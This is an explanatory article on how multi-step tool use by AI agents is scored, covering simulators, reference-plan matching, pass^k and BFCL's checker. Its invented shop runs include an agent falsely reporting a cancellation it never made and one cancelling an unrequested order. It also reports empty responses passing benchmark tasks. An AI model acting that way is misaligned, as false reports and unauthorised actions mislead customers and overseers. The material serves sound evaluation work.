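# Scoring multi-step tool use by AI agents: deterministic simulators and LLM judges

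## Tools, plans and graders: the basic notions

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks using other software. If a user asks it in ordinary words to move a flight to Thursday, it looks up the booking, reads the fare rules, changes the reservation and reports back, choosing each step based on what the previous one returned. In the survey *AI Agent Systems*, Xu (2026) describes such an agent as a controller that turns a person's intent into procedures, and warns that small errors compound in long procedures.

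Anyone who builds or buys an agent wants to know how often it completes its task, but reading every run by hand is slow. One automatic method runs the agent against a simulated service, such as a copy of an airline's booking system, and compares the final data with a correct result worked out beforehand. Another gives the record of the run to a second language model and asks whether the agent succeeded. According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) use the first method, while companies with live customers use the second because they have no stored result to compare against. People tend to treat the two verdicts as interchangeable.

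### How an agent uses tools

A tool is a function that a developer allows the model to request. The developer describes it in a short schema that gives its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* mentions examples such as looking up a user's account and issuing a refund for a lost order. A tool call is one request to run a named function with given arguments, and the tool result is what the function returns.

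A model uses a tool by writing a structured request, or tool call, which other code carries out, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The application sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with one or more tool calls, and the application executes them, adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model replies with a message that contains no tool calls.

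Some tools only read data, and others change it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, gives its retail agent seven tools that write to the shop's database and eight that do not. Only the changes to the database remain after the conversation ends.

### One small task and five runs

An invented shop has two orders in its database. Order 17 cost €40 and order 18 cost €25, and both are pending. A customer asks the agent to cancel order 17 and say how much the refund will be. The shop refunds the full price. The agent has four tools: `list_orders` shows all orders with their prices, `read_order` shows one order, `cancel_order` cancels one, and `reinstate_order` returns a cancelled order to pending. The database stores only each order's number, price and status.

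| Run | Tool calls, in order | Final message to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| A | `list_orders`, `read_order(17)`, `cancel_order(17)` | Order 17 is cancelled, refund €40 |
| B | `list_orders`, `cancel_order(17)` | Order 17 is cancelled, refund €40 |
| C | `list_orders`, `cancel_order(18)`, `reinstate_order(18)`, `read_order(17)`, `cancel_order(17)` | Order 17 is cancelled, refund €40 |
| D | `list_orders` | Order 17 is cancelled, refund €40 |
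| E | `list_orders`, `read_order(17)`, `cancel_order(17)` | Order 17 is cancelled, refund €65 |

The trajectory of a run is the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results, in order. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write it as an alternating sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂, x₂ and so on, where x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, a is an action and o is the observed result. In run B, a₀ is the call to `list_orders` and o₁ is the list with its prices. The shop's data change only after a₁, the cancellation. An ordinary log holds the actions and observations, so anyone who also wants the states must reconstruct them or have the simulator save them.

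A plan is a sequence or graph of tool calls meant to complete a task. The agent may write it in advance, or an observer may reconstruct it from the trajectory afterwards. A graph records which calls depend on others. For example, cancelling an order requires its number, which an earlier call may have to supply. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separates planning, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying them out. An agent can have a sound plan and still make a mistake when executing one of its steps.

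Benchmark authors usually record one plan that works, called the reference plan. Here, that is run A. Run B takes an alternative valid path, which is a sequence of calls that completes the task correctly but differs from the reference plan. It skips `read_order` because the list already shows the price.

The final state is the contents of the service's data when the run ends. Runs A, B, C and E all finish with order 17 cancelled and order 18 pending. Run D finishes with both orders pending, regardless of what the agent says in its last message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a similar example of a booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

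A gold annotation is the stored correct final state, answer or set of actions used to check a run. For the shop, it would record order 17 as cancelled, order 18 as pending and the figure 40. Yao and colleagues store the correct write actions, which determine the target database. For some tasks, they also store pieces of text that the agent's replies must contain.

### Simulators and graders

Testing an agent on a live shop would cancel real orders, and the shop would be in a different state for each test. A deterministic simulator avoids both problems. It is a program that replaces the real service and returns the same result for the same call in the same state. In τ-bench, every tool is a Python function that takes the current database and a call, and returns a new database and a result. Only this part of the benchmark is deterministic, because a language model plays the customer and the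 conversation differs from one run to the next.

For very large sets of tools, a lookup table takes less work to build than a simulator because nobody has to program each tool. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) describes a table that matches a tool name and its arguments to an outcome. A language model wrote the outcomes in advance, following an annotated plan for each task. Any call without a matching entry returns a failure signal. A table made from run A alone would therefore have no entry for `cancel_order(18)` and would return a failure, whereas a simulated database would cancel the order.

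A grader is the program, language model or person that scores a run. Programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, but Anthropic calls them brittle when a valid result departs from the expected pattern. The most common program check is exact match, which passes a run only if its result equals the gold annotation under a fixed comparison rule. A large language model (LLM) judge is prompted to read a run and decide whether, or how well, it succeeded. It can handle free-form answers, but it costs more than code and may give different verdicts on the same run. Human reviewers are the usual standard for calibrating LLM judges, but they are the slowest and most expensive graders.

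Graders also differ in the information they use. In Im's experiments, the judge reads the conversation, while the benchmark's own scoring checks the final state. A judge that receives only the messages of run D sees no evidence against the claim that order 17 is cancelled.

### A call, a plan, an outcome

An evaluation can score a single tool call, the whole plan or the outcome. In *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) reserve "tool use" for one invocation, "planning" for choosing and ordering several, and "task completion" for reaching the goal. Benchmarks differ in which of these they score. According to *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard scores individual calls, while τ-bench scores the final database.

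*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a tool call as correct if the agent picks the right tool, supplies valid arguments and makes the call at an appropriate point in the trajectory. Tool-use accuracy is the number of correct calls divided by the total number of calls.

An agent can make accurate calls and still fail the task, as two runs in the shop show. In run D, the agent makes one call, using the right tool at the right moment, but stops before making another call the task needs. A measure that only counts errors among the calls made does not detect this omission. In run E, the agent makes every necessary call correctly but gives the customer a wrong figure in its final message.

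Length is a further reason. Suppose a task needs ten steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent. The chance of ten correct steps in a row is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

If errors are independent, an agent that gets 95% of single steps right will complete only about 60% of ten-step tasks without an error, and 36% of twenty-step tasks. To complete 95% of ten-step tasks without an error, it would need to get about 99.5% of single steps right.

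The chance of completing N steps without error is p^N, where p is the accuracy of each step. Sinha and colleagues solve for the length H at which the success rate falls to a chosen value s, which gives H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p). With s at one half, H is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 at 99%. A gain of only four percentage points on a test of single calls therefore makes the manageable task about five times as long.

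The calculation assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and real agents violate both assumptions. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a dictionary of words and numbers, telling them which words to look up, and having them keep a running sum. The plan was in the prompt, so only execution could fail. The best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in a model's earlier answers, its later answers got worse. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

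The formula also assumes that one wrong step makes the task fail. In Run C, however, the agent cancels the wrong order, notices and repairs the damage. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, in 18.0% where they recovered from some, and in 20.6% where they recovered from none. These figures do not prove that recovery causes completion, because errors may be easier to repair in tasks that are also easier to finish. They do show that agents can complete a task without recovering from their errors. Wang and colleagues accordingly treat p^N as a baseline, and the true success rate may be higher or lower.

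### Which of the five should pass?

In runs A and B, the customer gets everything they asked for. In run D, the agent leaves the order in place but tells the customer it was cancelled. In run E, the agent cancels the right order but quotes €65, the price of both orders together, so the customer will expect money that never comes. A person reading the five runs would probably pass A and B and fail D and E without much hesitation.

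Run C is harder to judge. The customer ends up with the right order cancelled and the right figure, but the agent also briefly cancelled an order that nobody had mentioned. Although the database keeps no trace of this, in a real shop it might trigger an alarming email or release the last item in stock to another buyer. Wang and colleagues distinguish task completion, which requires only that the goal hold in the last state, from policy-compliant completion, which also requires that the agent had authority to take every action along the way. Run C completes the task, but it does not comply if the customer's request authorised changes only to order 17. The shop therefore has to decide which of the two counts as success before it picks a grader.

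A grader can score a wrong run as a success (a false pass) or a correct run as a failure (a false fail). Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found a source of false passes in τ-bench's airline tasks. Some of those tasks ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and decline. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. As an example of a false fail, Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor benchmark, after finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

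### Reliability and validity

A grader is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it scores the same run again, and valid if its verdicts track real success. Im takes this distinction from measurement theory. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

A deterministic program is reliable by construction but not necessarily valid. For example, a program that passed every run would be consistent, but it would also pass the runs that failed. With LLM judges, both properties need measuring, and good results on one are weak evidence for the other. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models and found that high agreement between repeated verdicts often occurred alongside severe position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Running a judge twice cannot expose a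 bias that is present both times. Detecting such a bias requires an outside standard, usually the judgments of people who have examined the runs.

### Repeated attempts

The same agent may also cancel the right order on one attempt and the wrong one on the next, which matters to a shop that serves thousands of customers. Yao and colleagues proposed measuring this consistency with pass^k, the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it suits work where someone can pick out the good attempt.

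If an agent completes a given task with probability θ, its pass^k on that task is θ^k. At 75% per attempt, three successes in a row have a chance of about 42%. Nobody observes θ directly, so testers run the task n times, count c successes and compute

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The ratio is the share of all groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With six successes in eight attempts and k = 3, that is 20 groups out of 56, or 36%. Cubing the observed rate of 6/8 gives 42%, and on average this shortcut runs too high. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran 507 business tasks twenty times each, sets out both formulas.

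Averaging over tasks matters when reading published figures. In 2024 GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8, the chance of completing a task on all eight attempts, averaged over tasks, was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or roughly 2%. The agent must have completed some tasks nearly every time and others seldom.

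Grading errors also affect pass^k. If an agent never fails but the grader wrongly rejects a random 5% of its runs, the measured pass^8 will be about 66%. If the grader instead rejects one particular valid path every time, and the agent always takes that path, the task scores zero no matter how many attempts the agent makes.

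## Comparing a plan with a reference plan

A grader that rejects the same valid path on every attempt usually does so because it compares the agent's calls with a single stored plan. This comparison needs a reference plan and a rule for deciding when two plans agree, but no simulated service or second language model. The rules differ a good deal in strictness, so a run can fail under one and get close to full marks under another.

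### Planning in advance and planning step by step

An agent can write its whole plan before anything runs, or it can choose each call after reading the result of the previous one. In the shop example, an agent that plans in advance would choose all its calls before seeing the list of orders. When a later step needs an earlier result, the plan includes a placeholder such as "the text returned by step 1".

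*m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared writing a whole plan at once with planning step by step in ten language models. A typical task was to identify a garment in a photograph and look up its cultural background, which takes an image classifier and an encyclopedia search. Every model chose its tools more accurately when it wrote the whole plan at once. Models that planned step by step tended to stop as soon as a tool reported success, even if the request was only partly completed. The gap was already narrower for GPT-4 than for weaker models, and no task needed more than three tools, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

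Scoring a plan separately from the final answer is still useful. If an image classifier mistakes a kimono for a bathrobe, the answer is wrong even though the plan was right, and a check on the answer alone would count this as bad planning. Comparing the plan with a reference plan distinguishes an agent that chose the wrong tools from one that chose the right tools but got a bad result from them.

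A plan that runs without errors may still be wrong. Ma and colleagues gave some models feedback from a program that checked whether the tools existed, fitted together and had the right argument names. For Llama-2-13B, the feedback raised the share of plans that ran without errors from 38% to 68%, but the model's score for choosing the right tools fell from 42 to 39.

### Exact structural match

Under the strictest rule, a plan passes only if every step equals the corresponding step of the reference. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterBench*, apply this rule to 233 disaster-response tasks. A model reads the descriptions of 26 tools, for jobs such as short-range rain forecasting and flood-depth prediction, and writes a plan. The reference plans have one to nine steps. The evaluation compares plans and runs none of the tools. Its exact-match score is

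EM = 1 if T̂ = T and ŝₜ = sₜ for every t, and 0 otherwise,

where T is the number of steps in the reference, T̂ is the number in the model's plan, and sₜ and ŝₜ are the steps at position t. Two steps are equal if they use the same tool, bind the same parameters, depend on the same earlier steps and take the same content from them. A plan of a different length therefore scores zero, however good its steps are.

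Three other measures help locate the errors in a plan. Tool accuracy is the share of tasks in which every step uses the right tool, whereas the tool-use accuracy defined earlier is a share of calls. Parameter accuracy requires the right tools plus matching inputs and outputs at every step. Dependency accuracy requires the right tools plus matching links between steps. A plan can meet the requirements for parameter accuracy without meeting those for dependency accuracy, or the reverse, and an exact match meets the requirements for all three measures.

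The best result in the study was 73.39%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Tool accuracy was typically 5 to 11 percentage points above exact match. The gap was widest for Llama-3.3-70B, which chose the right sequence of tools in 60.94% of tasks but produced a fully matching plan in only 38.63%. Scores also fell as plans got longer. Gemini was nearly perfect on one-step tasks but matched only 53–61% of four-step ones, depending on how the researchers prompted it. Some of that decline may come from the exact-match rule, since a longer plan has more places where an acceptable variant can differ from the reference.

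Chen and colleagues argue that the strictness is justified because one wrong link can give a later tool the wrong intermediate result. They also treat order as fixed because later steps use what earlier ones produce. This is convincing for steps that depend on each other, but 32 of the tasks branch, with one output feeding several later steps. If two of those steps don't use each other's results, either could come first, yet a comparison by position accepts only one order.

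Extra steps raise a similar doubt. The study records where each failed plan first departs from its reference. In 7–16% of failures, depending on the prompting method, that departure is a plausible call that the reference lacks. Chen and colleagues call these "hallucinated steps", a label that covers both harmless extra lookups and calls that spoil the workflow.

Run B in the shop has two calls and the reference has three, so it scores zero on exact match and on the other three measures.

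### Matching calls in any order

A looser rule ignores position and asks how many of the reference calls appear in the run. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, describe one version, which is part of their evaluation library AuditKIT. Imagine the run's calls in a left-hand column and the reference calls in a right-hand column, with a line between any two that could count as the same call. The program then keeps as many lines as it can without using any call twice. This is a maximum bipartite matching, M, and it gives two scores:

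precision = |M| / number of calls in the run

recall = |M| / number of calls in the reference

Low precision means the agent made calls that aren't in the reference plan, and low recall means it left out some of the plan's calls. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, combines them in one number.

Whoever sets up the test decides when two calls count as the same. The tool names must always match. The tester can require the arguments to be equal, allow the run's call to have extra arguments as long as it includes all those in the reference, or ignore arguments altogether.

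The word "maximum" matters when one call could pair with several others. Suppose `list_orders` took optional filters, extra arguments were allowed, and the reference contained `list_orders(status=pending)` and `list_orders(status=pending, under=30)`, but the agent made these two calls in the opposite order. A program that pairs each call with the first partner it finds would match the agent's longer call to the shorter reference call, leaving the agent's shorter call without a partner. A maximum matching pairs both. Arora and colleagues read the code of existing tools and found this first-come pairing in three of them, including the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

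With run A as the reference and equal arguments required, the five runs score as follows.

| Run | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| C | 0 | 3/5 | 3/3 | 0.75 |
| D | 0 | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| E | 1 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |

Run B now gets most of the credit. But run E, in which the agent promises the customer €25 too much, still scores higher because its calls are identical to run A's and the error is in the message, so no pass mark on this scale would accept B and reject E.

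If a score ignores the sequence of calls, an agent that cancelled order 17 before looking it up would score the same as run A. AuditKIT therefore also measures whether the agent issued independent calls together and dependent calls one after another. Arora and colleagues state that such scores measure adherence to the reference and do not establish that the task succeeded.

### Trajectory scores beside the final answer

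If a benchmark reports both how closely an agent's calls match the reference and whether its answer is right, readers can see how often the two measures disagree. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 5,670 queries over 1,228 tools. Its trajectory exact match compares only tool names, and for independent calls the reference is an unordered set. Inclusion is the share of reference tools that the agent used, and a third measure checks the arguments.

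The argument check is necessary because comparing only tool names can miss a serious mistake. An agent that called `list_orders`, `read_order(18)` and `cancel_order(18)` would match run A's tool names but cancel the wrong order.

On queries that state the request indirectly, GPT5-mini matched the reference tools exactly 15.5% of the time but gave the right final answer 38.0% of the time. It therefore answered at least 22.5% of those queries correctly without an exact match. On tasks with dependent steps, Qwen3-235B matched the tools in 82.4% of cases and answered correctly in 79.1%, so in at least 3.3% of cases it named the right tools but gave a wrong answer.

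These gaps show that exact match and answer accuracy cannot substitute for each other, even within one benchmark. They do not measure how many valid alternative paths exist, because a language model judged the final answers, and such judges make mistakes. A model can also call the wrong tools and still answer from what it learned in training, as He and colleagues point out.

### The premises behind matching

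Scoring a plan by how closely it matches a reference plan assumes that the reference is correct, that no other plan is correct, and that similarity to the reference measures how well the agent planned. If all three assumptions held, an exact match would separate correct plans from incorrect ones, and a partial score would measure how far off an incorrect plan was.

Benchmark authors can make sure the reference is correct, but it takes work. For *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built 145 tasks on live government services. An expert who had written none of the tasks audited them all and found errors in seven. The researchers also ran each reference plan, gave the results to a language model and compared the model's answer with the stored one. Leaving aside the model's own failures, 80% of tasks passed this check the first time, and the team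 corrected the rest until all passed. Reading a plan does not always reveal that it will fail: in m&m's, three annotators unanimously approved 1,565 of 4,427 generated plans, but the team later discarded 349 of those because they gave poor results when run.

It is harder to ensure that each task has only one correct plan. He et al. removed duplicate tools so that each job would have one obvious tool. Chen et al. kept similar tools on purpose and asked experts to confirm that each task description fitted exactly one workflow. These measures help, but even very short plans can have correct alternatives. One two-step plan in m&m's classifies an image and then generates text. Ma et al. found three alternatives to it, because captioning, visual question answering or object detection could each replace the classifier. Some benchmarks instead store several accepted plans for a task.

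A small example from Kim and colleagues tests both uniqueness and the value of similarity. A tank needs 20 units, and the reference plan is the single call `fillTank(amount=20)`. If the tank starts empty and arguments must be equal, order-free matching gives these scores:

| Run | Final level | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fillTank(20)` | 20 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1.00 |
| `fillTank(10)`, `fillTank(10)` | 20 | 0/2 | 0/1 | 0 |
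| `fillTank(20)`, `fillTank(10)` | 30 | 1/2 | 1/1 | 0.67 |

The agent that fills the tank correctly in two stages scores 0, while the one that overfills it scores 0.67. Comparing only names does not fix this, because both two-call runs then score 0.67. In this case, similarity to the reference does not rank the correct run above the incorrect one.

How often a correct plan differs from the reference plan depends on the tools. When the effects of calls add up, cancel out or replace one another, many different plans can reach the same state. A chain of lookups in which each call needs a code from the one before allows far fewer alternatives, so a mismatch with the reference is better evidence of a mistake.

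Kim and colleagues respond by checking the outcome first, through the final answer, the resulting data or both. They report a separate action score, which averages the share of reference calls found anywhere in the run and an efficiency term that penalises repeated and surplus calls. The two scores can rank models differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 47% of tasks on a single attempt and had an action score of 0.43, while GPT-5.1 solved 37% and scored 0.59. The researchers average the action score only over tasks that a model solved, so a model that also solves long tasks, where even correct runs tend to include unnecessary calls, can score lower.

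The efficiency term still depends on the assumption that no correct run is shorter than the reference. Part of the term divides the annotated best number of calls by the number the agent made. If run A were the annotated plan, this ratio would be 3/2 for run B, above the intended maximum of one.

### Validating a plan without a reference

Classical planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, can test whether a plan is correct without a reference plan. A task consists of an initial state s₀, a set of actions, a set of goal states G and a transition function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s. An action a is applicable in state s if γ(s, a) is defined. A plan a₁, …, a_T is executable if each action aₜ is applicable in sₜ₋₁, the state reached by the actions before it. The plan is valid if it is executable and its final state, s_T, is in G.

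Suppose the shop can cancel only pending orders and reinstate only cancelled ones, and the goal is for order 17 to be cancelled and order 18 to be pending. Then runs A, B and C are valid. Run D is executable but misses the goal. Run E is also valid, because the model of the shop includes orders but not messages. An agent that cancelled order 17 twice would fail even though the final state was right, because the second cancellation is not applicable. In the tank example, if the goal is exactly 20 units, two calls of 10 pass, and a call of 20 followed by a call of 10 fails.

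Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) used this test on language models in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They wrote 50 tasks in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, and translated them into ordinary English for the models. The tasks involved stacking blocks, moving balls with a two-gripper robot, delivering packages, assigning traffic to servers and placing hospital patients. Ten of the tasks had no solution. A program called VAL checked every action against the hidden formal model.

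Each of four models attempted the tasks under two conditions. Offline, the model wrote a complete plan or declared the task unsolvable. Online, it acted through tools and could inspect the current state at any time, but it failed the episode as soon as it attempted an inapplicable action. GPT-4o achieved the best result in both conditions, solving 77.5% of the 40 solvable tasks offline, with a prompt to reason first, and 40% online.

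The online agents did worse than the offline models, although they could have read the task with four calls, written the same plan and carried it out within their budget of calls. They looked at the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and an inapplicable action ended 84% of their failed runs. Inapplicable actions also appeared in 89% of the failed offline plans.

With a simple prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite wrote executable plans for 45% of the solvable tasks, but only 25% reached the goal. A comparison with a reference plan would lose this diagnosis, which is useful to a grader, because it would group together plans that break a rule, plans that obey every rule but miss the goal, and valid plans that differ from the reference. Such valid plans must be common in tasks like the robot's, where it can often move the balls in any order.

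The models also did poorly on unsolvable tasks, which they recognised in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). A model got credit only if it declared the task impossible, so an agent could not pass by doing nothing, whereas one that gave empty responses did pass tasks in τ-bench.

The numbers are a poor guide to current agents. All four models are old, and none was trained to reason at length. There were only 50 tasks, and each configuration ran once. Ending the episode after one inapplicable action is also harsher than what most real services do, which is to return an error and let the agent try again. Whatever models are tested, the method requires someone to write down the conditions and effects of every action, and a validator can check plans only against what that person wrote.

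### Whether agents follow the plans they state

All these methods can score either a plan the agent writes in advance or the calls it makes. The choice matters if agents depart from their plans, and two studies from September 2026 examine whether they do.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models state a plan and then act through ReAct, a common loop in which the model reasons, takes one action and reads the result. A rule-based program matched the stated steps to the actions. It counted a plan as followed if every step it could score occurred in the stated order, even with extra actions in between.

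In their summary, the researchers report that models kept 22–45% of plans on three benchmarks, which cover household tasks in a text world, web tasks and software repair. Their detailed results include a lower figure, 12.1% for Gemma-4-26B on software repair. On a fourth benchmark, WebArena, the models kept 42–68%. Models kept a smaller share of longer plans. In the household tasks, they kept 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

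These percentages are rough. On 100 household runs, the program agreed with two human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other at only 0.35, so people also found it hard to say whether an agent had followed its plan.

Oota and colleagues also asked a language model to grade the plans for the household tasks from 0 to 3. Across individual tasks, the correlation between grades and success was weak, never stronger than 0.181. DeepSeek-V4's plans for the ReAct loop averaged 2.84, but it completed only 48% of tasks. When separate software made it work through a tree of subgoals, its plans averaged 2.72 and it completed about 84%. Most average grades were near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a correlation, but a grader that gives nearly every plan a high grade is also of little use for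 predicting success.

Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, supplied the agent's plans and varied one detail. In each test, the agent could usefully read two items, A and B, in either order. One plan put A first, an otherwise identical plan put B first, and a third condition had no plan. The main experiment recorded 3,200 such decisions on 160 tasks.

On the retail tasks, the model GPT-5.6 Luna read A first in 90.89% of cases with the A-first plan, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% with the B-first plan. Switching from the A-first plan to the B-first plan lowers the rate by 90.63 points, so the agent does follow the plan. Removing the A-first plan lowers it by only 5.99 points, because the agent usually reads A first even without a plan. Someone who only removed the plan might wrongly conclude that the agent ignores plans.

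That default could come from the order in which the account records were listed. When Li and colleagues reversed that order in a second experiment, Luna's rate of choosing A without a plan fell from 96.7% to zero, though it still followed either plan every time. If a reference plan read A first and steps were matched by position, reversing the records would take the same agent from almost always matching that step to never matching it, even though both orders are correct and its planning has not changed.

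Following the plan did not reliably lead to success either. Over 1,080 complete episodes, success rates with a plan were between 19.4 points lower and 8.3 points higher than without one. In the retail and airline tasks, every confidence interval for the difference included zero. The study had only 40 tasks, too few to rule out a real benefit or harm.

The two studies are compatible because a short instruction about what to read first can control the next choice almost completely, while an agent working through its own six-step plan usually drops or reorders a step. A score for the text of a plan is therefore good evidence about the run only if software executes the plan as written. If the agent is free to choose each call, the evaluator should instead score the sequence of calls in the trajectory.

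## Exact-match scoring in a deterministic simulator

An evaluator can run an agent's calls in a simulated service and check the resulting data, rather than compare the calls with a reference plan. For example, a check on a tank's level passes two calls of 10 units as well as one call of 20. This method accepts many plans that comparing calls would reject, but it needs a working copy of the service and a correct result for every task.

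### One evaluation, step by step

To score a run in the shop, the evaluation program loads a copy of the starting data, in which orders 17 and 18 are both pending. The simulator executes each of the agent's calls on this copy, updates the data if the call writes to them, and returns a result. When the agent stops, the program loads a second copy of the starting data, executes the reference plan's calls on it, and compares the two copies.

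The reference calls need their own copy of the database because the agent has already changed the first one. If order 17 is already cancelled, a second `cancel_order(17)` may only return an error. Running the reference calls also means that nobody has to write out the correct database by hand, and that the correct result updates if a bug in a tool is later fixed.

In the notation used above for classical planning, each call aₜ takes the state from sₜ₋₁ to sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The agent's n calls lead from the starting state s₀ to sₙ, and the reference calls lead from the same s₀ to a state g. The run passes if

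v(sₙ) = v(g),

where v picks out the parts of the state that the benchmark compares. The equality is exact, but the benchmark's authors choose v, and a difference that v leaves out cannot affect the verdict.

For a large database, the program can compare hashes instead of full contents. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string. Identical data always produce the same string, and a match between different data is very unlikely. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, used hashes to compare databases in AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine everyday apps. They encoded the rows of each table, sorted them so that row order wouldn't affect the hash, and hashed the result.

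After run A, the shop's sorted rows might read:

`17 | 40 | cancelled`
`18 | 25 | pending`

Runs B, C and E produce the same two lines and therefore the same hash. Run D has "pending" in the first line, so its hash is different. Comparing hashes shows that two states differ but not where, so a program that has to explain a failure still needs the rows.

Some data differ between runs even when the agent does everything right. If the shop stored the time of each cancellation, two correct runs would rarely match unless the scorer ignored that column or the simulator's clock was frozen. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) met this problem in *CAREFUL-BENCH* when they compared states in another set of simulated services, and they excluded the random-number generators, a clock reading, a description and a stored price quote. Storing more data can also change which runs match. If the shop kept a log of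 every status change, run C would no longer match run A, because the log would show that the agent had cancelled and reinstated order 18.

### From call syntax to final state

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which ranks models by how well they use tools, began by checking function calls without running them. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe parsing each call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured form of the function name and its arguments that a program can compare with the expected call. The method extends easily to thousands of functions because nobody has to implement them. However, it rejects some correct calls. *Switchcraft* (2026), which presents a system for choosing the model that handles each request, lists examples and its own fixes.

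Kovalenko and Redchych identify three generations of such checks. The first compared syntax trees, the second executed the call, and the current one compares the state that a series of calls leaves in a simulated service. According to the PyPI page *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the leaderboard added multi-turn tasks in its third version and tests of web search, memory management and sensitivity to output format in its fourth.

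A syntax check works for a request that one call can satisfy. When a task takes several calls, the right arguments for a later call depend on what the earlier calls did, and different sequences of calls can complete the same task. Comparing the resulting states handles both problems, provided someone has programmed the simulated services.

### How BFCL checks a conversation

BFCL's multi-turn part has 800 test conversations, 200 in each of four categories. The conversations use eight simulated services: a file system, a messaging app, a social network, a ticket system, a trading account, a travel agency, a car and a calculator. Together the services offer 128 functions. Each conversation has several prewritten user turns and a reference list of calls for each turn.

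Kovalenko and Redchych read the checker's source code. For each turn, it converts the model's output into calls and executes them in order on one set of services. It executes the reference calls on another set. The turn passes if both of these conditions hold:

- **Equal state:** every service has the same public attributes in both sets. An attribute is a named piece of data inside a service. Python programmers mark private attributes with a leading underscore, and the checker skips those.
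- **Matching results:** every result that the reference calls returned on this turn also appears among the results the agent has obtained so far, in any order. If the reference obtained the same result twice, the agent must have obtained it twice.

The requirement on results matters for requests that only read data. Looking up a share price doesn't change the state, so the state alone cannot show whether the agent looked it up. However, the requirement also restricts the path an agent can take. With run A as the reference, run B would fail because its agent never obtained the result of `read_order(17)`. Run E would pass because the checker compares what the tools returned and ignores what the agent tells the user.

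A conversation passes only if every turn passes. It fails if the model makes no calls on a turn where the reference has calls, or if the model exceeds a step limit.

Comparing after every turn is stricter than comparing once at the end. The agent in run C repairs its mistake before the turn ends and loses no credit, but an agent that repaired the same mistake one turn later would already have failed. Liu and Han (2026) add in *Asking Earns Nothing* that a model can also fail by finishing some work a turn earlier than the script expects, or by writing a value in a different notation.

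### What the BFCL checker ignores

Extra calls don't lower the score if the public state still matches at the end and the reference results are still present. The source code contains a check on the order of calls, but the developers have switched it off. An agent that deletes a file and recreates it therefore gets the same score as one that never touched it. CAREFUL-Bench adds a count of unrequested destructive calls, which lowers the leading open model's score considerably.

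Some extra calls hurt the score. *Switchcraft*, which uses BFCL's simulated services and lets the model keep calling tools until it stops, notes that one more call can spoil a turn the model had already solved. In the shop, an agent that correctly cancelled order 17 and then also cancelled order 18 would fail.

Private attributes can hide real mistakes. The file system stores its current folder in one, so the checker does not detect when an agent moves to the wrong folder unless a later call exposes the mistake, for instance by creating a file in the wrong place.

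The checker also skips any turn whose reference list is empty, and Liu and Han show that this undermines two of the four categories. In those categories, one turn is deliberately missing a necessary function or value. For example, a user might ask the agent to buy shares without naming the company. Under BFCL's task definition, the model should ask for the missing information or explain the problem, without calling a tool. The reference list for that turn is therefore empty, so the checker skips it regardless of what the model did.

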